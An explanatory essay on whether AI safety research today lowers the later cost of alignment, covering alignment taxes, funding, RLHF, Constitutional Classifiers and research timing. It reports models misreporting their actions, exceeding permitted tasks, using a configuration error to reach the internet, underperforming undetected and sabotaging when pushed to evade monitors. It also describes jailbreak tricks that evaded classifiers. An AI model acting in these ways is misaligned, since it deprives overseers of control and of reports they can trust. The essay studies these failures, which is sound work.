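# Does AI safety research now make alignment cheaper or likelier to succeed later?

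## What would it mean for research now to make alignment cheaper later?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment research is part of AI safety research, which includes any research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. For example, research on training methods that shape a chatbot's goals is both alignment and safety research, while research on filters that stop people from tricking the chatbot into giving dangerous advice is safety research but not alignment research.

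Companies, governments and charities now fund AI safety research, much of it on systems that nobody has built yet. As an investment, this spending pays off if it makes aligning those systems cheaper or more likely to succeed than it would otherwise have been.

People use the word "alignment" differently. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use it only for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, and by it they mean that the AI's goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. They exclude the routine training that makes today's chatbots produce fewer unwanted outputs. The main technique in that training relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, and Growiec and Prettner hold that it will not work for the far more capable systems they have in mind. They call this a consensus and cite two authors for it. If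 they are right, making today's technique much cheaper would do little to make it cheaper to align those later systems.

### What alignment costs

The alignment cost of a system is everything its developers spend or lose to bring it to a stated standard of alignment: research effort, computing power, performance and time. Any comparison over time has to hold that standard fixed, because a developer who settles for a less aligned system will have a lower cost even though alignment has not become cheaper.

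Many writers call all of this the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one. At one extreme, "No Tax", the aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, "Max Tax", it loses all of its performance. For questions of timing, it is more convenient to use the term only for the costs that developers incur again on each system they build or run, which excludes the one-time cost of finding the method.

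*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, by the new alignment research organisation Resolution, gives a recent example of the cost of finding a method. The grant, from a large charitable funder, pays for researchers and computing power to look for better methods.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, gives figures for the other costs in an early case. OpenAI had turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it to follow instructions with the help of human ratings. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, counting the code, the researchers, the computing power and the people who labelled answers. He thought most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model.

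The first version of InstructGPT also did worse than the original model on several standard tests of question answering and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike proposed measuring such losses by the extra computing power needed to make up for them. If a model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned version, the tax is 100 percent. As for delay, the team took about nine months to collect example prompts and answers, train the model on them, gather ratings, train it again and evaluate the result. These numbers come from the first generation of chatbots and are no guide to today's losses or delays.

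AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates cost, performance and date, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Its example is the proposal to train state-of-the-art systems to have human values. The author expected the resulting systems to perform very well and cost little extra, but expected the method to take longer to get working than its rivals. That delay would hardly matter in a slow transition to advanced AI, but in a fast one the method might be ready too late to use.

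Whether a cost recurs matters as much as its size. Leike compared two cases in which AI systems do the alignment research. If each new generation of models needs its own alignment work, worth 1 percent of the cost of developing that generation, then a 1,000 percent tax on the AI doing the work raises the cost to only 11 percent of development, provided the tax does not compound from one generation to the next. If a single discovery would work for every later model, the size of the tax matters only if it pushes the discovery's total cost above what humanity can fund in time.

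### Cheaper, likelier, or known sooner

Research done today could lower the later cost of an alignment method, raise the chance that it works on the system people need it for, or reveal earlier whether it will work at all. An invented example shows how one of these effects can occur without the others.

Suppose a developer will need an alignment method in 2030, and the only candidate would cost $1 billion to apply and has a 50% chance of working. One project cuts the cost to $600 million without changing the odds. Another raises the chance of success to 60% at the original cost. A third builds a test that will show in 2028 whether the method works. The test doesn't change the method's cost or its odds, but the developer now pays the $1 billion only if the result is good, so the expected cost falls to $500 million. A bad result also leaves two years to look for something else. If the developer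 would apply the method whatever the result, the test is worth nothing. A formal model has to treat the test differently from the other projects because it changes when people learn whether the method works, without changing whether it works.

Real projects also differ in whether they aim to lower the cost of alignment or improve its chance of success. OpenAI's nine-month process became cheaper when the team could reuse its data and code, which cut the time to about three months. But Leike warned that the same techniques would at some point fail on more capable models, and that developers would need others, such as AI assistance for the people who judge a model's answers. The saving therefore gave no reason to expect success on those later models. Resolution, by contrast, says little about cost. It aims either to reach "higher-confidence alignment" or to find evidence and obstacles that show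 why alignment is hard. Evidence that alignment is hard would not make any method cheaper or more likely to work, and might well raise estimates of the total cost, but it could be very valuable to a developer about to rely on a method that fails.

### The person who decides later

Lower cost also matters because somebody has to choose to pay it, so a cheaper method is more likely to be used. The developer in the example might refuse the method at $1 billion and accept it at $600 million, even though it is no more likely to work at the lower price.

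In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue for early research on the grounds that the people who direct the development of future AI systems will weigh benefits against drawbacks when deciding which safety features to include and how many. One drawback of a feature is the general capability that a system loses by having it. Researchers can reduce that loss, and increase its benefit, by working on the feature today. The research then affects a decision that other people make years later, even if those people care no more about safety than their predecessors did.

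The argument assumes that decision-makers are more likely to adopt alignment methods when the alignment tax is lower. Leike thought this was true of AI companies because their customers can easily switch suppliers, so even a 10 percent loss of performance might be prohibitive. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals were more widely adopted, though Leike called this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats getting developers to accept the tax, for instance by persuading them or helping them coordinate, as a separate approach from reducing it. If all developers have to meet the same standard, a method with a high tax puts none of them at a disadvantage.

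Hendrycks and Mazeika add that building safety in early is cheaper than retrofitting it, and that a feature left too late may be impossible to add. They cite an estimate that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development, but it comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense, so it applies only loosely to neural networks. Their central claim is that research now reduces the capability lost to safety features later. They support this with reasoning but no measurements, and they don't estimate how much a given amount of research would reduce the loss.

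### The next dollar, and the world without it

The return on a research project is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a charity pays a team that finds a useful method in 2027, and a company would otherwise have found it in 2029, the charity's money made the method available two years earlier. If no system needs the method before 2029, the money achieved almost nothing beyond freeing the company's researchers for other work.

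Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this standard to research itself, asking that safety research improve safety more than it would have improved "by default". Their example is anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice that an input is unlike anything it has seen. They compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the more accurate classifiers also tended to be better at detecting anomalies. Because the rest of the field pursues accuracy anyway, a researcher who improves anomaly detection only by making a classifier more accurate adds little. Improving it at the same level of accuracy does make a difference. They also say that early work on anomaly detection produced more mature techniques than would otherwise have existed. This claim is also counterfactual, but more speculative, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed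 without that work.

A funder also has to separate average from marginal returns. Suppose a field has spent $500 million and saved later developers $5 billion. The average return is $10 per dollar spent. If the next $100 million would save only $150 million, the marginal return is $1.50 per dollar, and a new donor should use that figure to decide.

Marginal returns should fall, since researchers tend to take the most promising problems first. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that they do not fall steeply for the worst risks. They measure reliability in "nines", where a system with success probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each further nine divides the chance of failure by ten and, if catastrophes strike at random at a steady rate, makes the expected wait for one ten times longer. But the value of an extra nine depends heavily on how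 often the world runs the risk. For a method that has to work once, going from 90 to 99 percent removes nine percentage points of risk, and going on to 99.9 percent removes only another 0.9. The argument also leaves out the resources needed to gain each extra nine.

The marginal return can also differ between donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that the opportunities it could recommend to outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Some good projects fell outside what Good Ventures would fund, and some policy groups needed money from more than one source. Coefficient Giving wrote the article to attract donors.

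### Who pays for the research, and who does it

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The organisation also reports that its own staff time is the main limit on how far it can expand.

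The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, has the fullest list of the other funders. Its entries total roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. The compiler calls many of the entries best guesses and notes that some money is counted twice, when one funder passes it to another. The 2025 entry for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, the compiler's sum of public grants from two of its funds, while the organisation's own figure is $351 million. Much of the growth outside Coefficient Giving is extrapolated. The compiler doubled a half-year figure to get $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, up from $60 million the year before, and estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, up from nothing.

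All of this is still small beside climate philanthropy, which Coefficient Giving put at $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. If the 2026 estimates are right and climate giving has not changed, it is now nearer five to eight times as large.

Alignment research receives only part of the money, and the larger sums announced are often for something broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, but technical work on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from AI, is only one of the causes it covers. The sums clearly meant for alignment are smaller. Resolution's grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on its need for computing power. According to Resolution, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a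 £30 million fund called the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to that fund.

These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, much of it in the form of computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years, but the pledge doesn't show how much it actually used. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from a laboratory that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, but that share is an assumption of the model and has not been measured. Outside the laboratories, The News International reported in October 2026, in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, that Nvidia would supply British researchers with $50 million of computing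 power a year for five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents.

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on the rest of the field, such as policy and advocacy, up from his estimate of 300 and 100 for 2022. He made an informed guess for each organisation based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. At the large companies he counted teams that work on safety full-time, so he may have missed many employees who work on it occasionally. His technical category is also broader than alignment, since it includes work on resistance to attack. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

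## Has past alignment research lowered later costs?

Learning from human preferences is the clearest case of early alignment research that developers later used. Researchers scaled it up to video games and simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

### From video games to InstructGPT

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table. A person could score the system's behaviour directly, but the system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch it all would cost too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) aimed to cut the human feedback needed by several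 orders of magnitude.

They showed people pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It assigns each clip a total reward R and turns the two totals into a probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

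If the reward model gives two clips equal totals, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first clip's total is higher by 2, the predicted chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to fit people's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile the system practises against the reward model, which can score any number of attempts without human help. People had to judge less than 1 percent of the practice. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

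Christiano and his co-authors list ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and they took their basic approach from work published in 2012 and 2014. The tasks in that work were much simpler, and people compared whole runs instead of short clips. By using clips, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

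The next year, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues gave the system human demonstrations as well as comparisons (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). In seven of nine games, it beat a system that only imitated people. They also reported cases of reward hacking, in which a system finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people did not want.

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 further on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

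Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The imitation stage took 4.9 and the final model 60, together 1.8 percent of the original training. An outside paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), estimates only 0.1 percent for the imitation stage and 0.2 percent for the stage that used comparisons. Both estimates are well below Leike's 5 to 20 percent for the whole project, so computation was probably the smaller part of the project's cost.

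Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

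The method also takes less computing time than it used to. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, with methods that don't need the model to generate new answers during training. On 100,000 samples, PPO took 730 hours on a single graphics processor and the alternatives took 65. Some of that difference may be because the PPO setup was not fully optimised, according to the paper.

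### Would somebody else have done it?

These figures show that alignment training was cheap by 2022. Whether the 2017 research made it cheap also depends on what OpenAI would have done without that research.

Christiano himself doubts that his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mattered much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defends his decision to work on the method between 2017 and 2020, but in the discussion below the essay he says he suspects someone else would have developed it if he had not. He believes the team that built ChatGPT would have turned to language models anyway and done "this or something else equally good". He also thinks training on good example conversations would have produced much the same chatbot.

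A critic in the same discussion thought the method mattered more. The critic said that no other capabilities-focused lab built its own version between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so badly in public. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations without reinforcement learning. If so, the next-best method was clearly worse, at least as Microsoft applied it. But Sydney is a single product, and it differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as being able to search the web.

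Christiano and the critic were arguing about whether the work had done harm by making AI more profitable, and this affected which side each took. If others would soon have built the method, Christiano's work did little to speed up the industry, but also little to make alignment cheaper. If the critic is right, the research deserves more of the blame for the commercial boom and more of the credit for the cheaper method.

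Christiano found another argument against the work more convincing. Most research that built on the method did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and began to work only on later ones, so researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and spent the time on approaches that suited small models. He had expected more ambitious techniques, in which AI systems debate each other or break a hard question into easier ones, to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

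### What preference learning has not fixed

Ouyang and colleagues reported several failures in InstructGPT. It made up facts and accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on their tests. They considered its greatest limitation to be that it usually followed a user's instructions even when the result could do harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

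Developers have since trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training. In 2025 Anthropic tested its chatbot Claude, with no protection beyond the model's training, on a collection of new jailbreaks, and Claude refused only 14 percent.

Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking in Atari games, and the problem may get worse as systems become more capable. A reward model learns what people approve of, and people can only judge what they can see and understand. If a system does a long task and then describes it, a rater who can't check the work may reward a good description of bad work. OpenAI reported a failure of this general kind in September 2026, when a new model misreported its actions in tests. The failure has not been publicly traced to preference learning, so it is evidence against OpenAI's training as a whole rather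 than against preference learning in particular.

### A safeguard that became much cheaper

The best measurements of a falling cost come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These protect Claude against misuse, chiefly by people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they are safety research but not strictly alignment research.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added two smaller language models to Claude, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer as Claude writes it. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. Claude refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7 percent and refusals on ordinary traffic by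 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The team had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a field. But the low cost figures come from the later version, which refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype.

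Attackers then found new ways to evade the classifiers, scattering a dangerous question across harmless-looking pieces of code or having Claude call chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer looked innocent on its own. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool, but it used 50 percent more computing power than the earlier pair of classifiers.

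A small classifier screened every conversation and passed the most suspicious 10 percent to a large one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every conversation. A probe then replaced the small classifier. The probe applies a simple formula to the calculations that Claude already performs while writing an answer, so it adds almost no compute. It passes on 5.5 percent of conversations, which reduces the total to about 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure.

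Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, beginning with their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design:

| System | Computing power (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
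| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in the computing power that classifiers need is large and fairly certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent to the computing power needed to run the model, down from 23.7 percent.

The evidence on refusals is weaker. Anthropic announced an 87 percent fall in the refusal rate, from the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 to 0.05 percent. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, the fall is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

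The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because it rests on very few events. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The team had also changed the target questions and rewards between tests. Still, the results give no sign that the cheaper system is less secure.

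Only part of the saving came from safety research. The later classifiers were built on newer, more efficient language models, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated large classifier alone cut computing costs by a factor of three. Anthropic would have developed those models anyway to sell them. Other groups were working on similar ideas. OpenAI already used a lightweight first filter to select conversations for closer checking, and a separate team had published work in 2025 on probes followed by larger classifiers. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to reduce a 23.7 percent overhead on its own product, so it would probably have found much of the saving without outside funding for safety.

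Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new constitution could adapt the classifiers to misalignment, where the danger comes from the model itself. If that works, the cheaper design would lower an alignment cost too. But a probe reads the internal workings of the model it monitors, and those workings may be harder to read in a model that is trying to avoid detection.

### Alignment costs in 2026

Some research aims at misalignment directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against scheming, in which an AI system hides its pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The study compared how often models took covert actions before and after the training. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which weakens this comparison but not the classifier tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognised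 a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so a lower rate of covert action could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

A year later, failures of this sort were still a problem for OpenAI, which announced on September 28, 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

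The new model was better in other respects. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. A model that persists longer is more useful, but it may also be more likely to violate a limit that keeps it from its goal.

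Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI has therefore not lost everything it spent on the model, and the cost is mainly the extra training and the sales it loses while customers wait. Anthropic launched a competing model on the day the news came out.

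OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, the company strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. But METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

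Much of the work done during the pause was computer security, which would be worthwhile even if every model were aligned. The delay still counts as a cost of alignment in the broad sense, because OpenAI would not have needed to pause if its model had stayed within the limits set for it.

Alignment research that reveals a failure before release can lower the total cost even though it raises the cost a developer sees. Without good tests, a company would have released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule and avoided the September costs, but its customers would have found the problems later, perhaps at much greater expense. These episodes are therefore weak evidence that years of alignment research have failed to reduce costs. The public reports estimate neither the September costs nor the later costs avoided, so they don't show whether OpenAI saved money overall.

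### Why the cases give no rate of return

The return on a piece of alignment research depends on what alignment would have cost without it. Nobody has observed that cost, because there is no second AI industry that developed without the research to compare with ours.

Any estimate of the savings depends heavily on what one assumes the industry would have done without the research. If a company spends $1 billion a year on running its models, cutting the overhead of its classifiers from 23.7 percent to 1 percent saves $227 million a year. If newer models and better software would have cut the old overhead to a third anyway, or 7.9 percent, the research saves only $69 million a year. If a competitor would have published the same design a year later, the saving lasts for one year. And if the company would have refused to run the classifiers at the old cost, the research raises its spending by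 $10 million a year, and the benefit is protection that customers would not otherwise have had.

Comparisons across years are also difficult because both the systems and the standard change. OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly on whether contractors liked its answers. It judged GPT-6.1 Astra on whether the model stayed within its authority while using software tools and then reported its work honestly. InstructGPT only wrote text, so it could not have failed in most of these ways. If a developer spends a larger share of its budget on alignment in 2026 than in 2022, the research may have been useless, or it may have kept the cost of a much harder task from rising further. A smaller share could mean that the research lowered the cost or that the developer lowered its standard.

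Preference learning and the classifiers are also well known because they succeeded. A funder in 2017 could not have known which line of research would reach a commercial product. Suppose it had backed ten projects at $10 million each, and one later saved developers $300 million while the rest saved nothing. The successful project would have saved $30 per dollar spent on it, but the ten together would have saved only $3 per dollar. Such a calculation should include the debate and decomposition methods that Christiano expected to work on small models, as well as projects that ended without a publication. Companies also have more reason to publicise research that made their safeguards cheaper than research that led nowhere.

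Researchers could remove some of these problems by taking a model from 2022 and aligning it again with current methods, to the standard that OpenAI used at the time. With the system and the standard fixed, the experiment would show how far the cost has fallen, much as the comparison of 730 and 65 hours did for one step of the training. It would not show whose work produced the saving, or whether the saving will carry over to models more capable than the people judging them.

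## Is the research better done now or later?

A funder who accepts that research can make alignment cheaper still has to decide when to pay for it. Spending the money in 2029 instead of 2026 would fund work on systems closer to the ones that matter most, perhaps with much better tools, but it would leave less time to use the results.

### Five considerations about timing

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord took up this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He was writing about all risks that could destroy humanity's future, with AI as a main example. He gave one reason to work later, which he called nearsightedness, and four reasons to work early.

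Nearsightedness means people see distant problems poorly. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was greater, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy work mattered more. If she had waited, she would have known more before choosing. An alignment researcher in 2014 might have studied systems that learn by playing games, not knowing that the leading systems of 2026 would first learn from huge amounts of human writing.

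Course setting, meaning work that changes a field's direction, is worth more the earlier it happens. Suppose preference learning will fail once people can no longer judge a model's answers. Researchers who prove this in 2026 can redirect years of other people's work, but little work will be left to redirect if they prove it just before developers build such a model.

Ord used "self-improvement" to mean a lasting gain in someone's abilities that takes little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. People who make the gain early can use it for longer. An example from alignment is Petri, an open-source program that puts AI models through simulated conversations and looks for bad behaviour. A team that learns to use Petri can test every later model with it.

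Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Recruiting slows once the most interested people have joined. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. In alignment, growth comes mostly from training programmes and new organisations. By McAleese's estimates, the number of people working in technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025.

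The last consideration, serial depth, applies when each step of a project has to wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers can't make up for a late start. Preference learning took five years to get from video games to InstructGPT, partly because researchers first needed language models good enough to train with it. Ord was least sure about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

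Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, and that growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth a hundred hours of specific research. Ord had no quantitative model behind these numbers. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the field academic standing or attracts recruits, though he valued such research for its effect on later work.

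His advice depended on having a lot of time. He cited a survey of experts whose median estimate for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company may miss that target, but a timeline that short could change the advice considerably. At a real return of 3 percent a year, an investment doubles in about 23 years but gains only 6 percent in two. A movement that grows 20 percent a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years but only 1.7 times as large in three.

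A shorter timeline weakens the case for growing the field first. It also weakens the case for delay, because the systems that need aligning may resemble the ones researchers can already study. If the deadline is a few years away, Ord's 2014 reasoning supports much more research on specific problems than he recommended then.

### How safety knowledge loses value

Safety knowledge can lose its value when AI systems change. If each year there is a 20 percent chance that a change in AI makes a given result useless, the result keeps 0.8³, or 51 percent, of its expected value when people need it three years later, and 11 percent when they need it ten years later. The ten-year loss would by itself account for most of Ord's tenfold discount.

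Early theoretical work on alignment is the usual example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, studied how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions, including how it could accept correction from its designers. Meanwhile, from about 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was taking over AI. Nobody writes a goal or a decision rule into such a network by hand, so critics doubt that theory about idealised agents is much use to people who train one.

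The criticism applies more strongly to techniques than to descriptions of problems. Theory about highly capable agents in general doesn't assume a particular design, so it could still matter for systems that come closer to an ideal agent. Some early descriptions of how AI can fail have also lasted. Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking in Atari games in 2018, and researchers in 2026 were still testing language models for it, though few of them would use the 2018 training methods. Tests fall in between, because the failure they measure may persist while their questions become too easy for newer models.

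Knowledge can also lose value much faster. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have another model read this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In March 2026 the news was still reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found that models could not reliably control their written reasoning, even when told to.

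Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes got away with sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, and OpenAI found no evidence that it hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company still monitors the model, but it concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not rely on the chain of thought.

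Some safety experts were more worried about Astra's design, a "looped Transformer", which can repeat its internal calculations before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not think it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting nonprofit and used to work at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

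What developers decide to build partly determines how fast safety knowledge loses value. If companies agreed to keep their models' reasoning readable, research on monitoring it would stay useful for longer. A method that relies on readable reasoning works only while models reason readably, so researchers have to develop it early for it to be of use. The difficulty of predicting what future systems will be like is a reason to put off research on them, but it doesn't apply to a useful property that current models have and may soon lose.

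### Letting AI systems do the research

The best reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do alignment research very cheaply. A million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of a human researcher's time at $150 an hour, or 250,000 hours of an AI agent's time at $4 an hour. If an hour of each were equally useful, a donor who waited for the agents would get about 37 times as much research, and on newer systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem, though he also examines how this could fail.

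Both prices come from an experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, they picked a small open model and asked a team of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to train the failure out of it.

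Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions as training data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the scores and build on each other's methods. They continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

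The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 percent on a test has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. With two shares, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one test and none on the other scores zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

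For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had not seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's simulated conversations, the trained models scored better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

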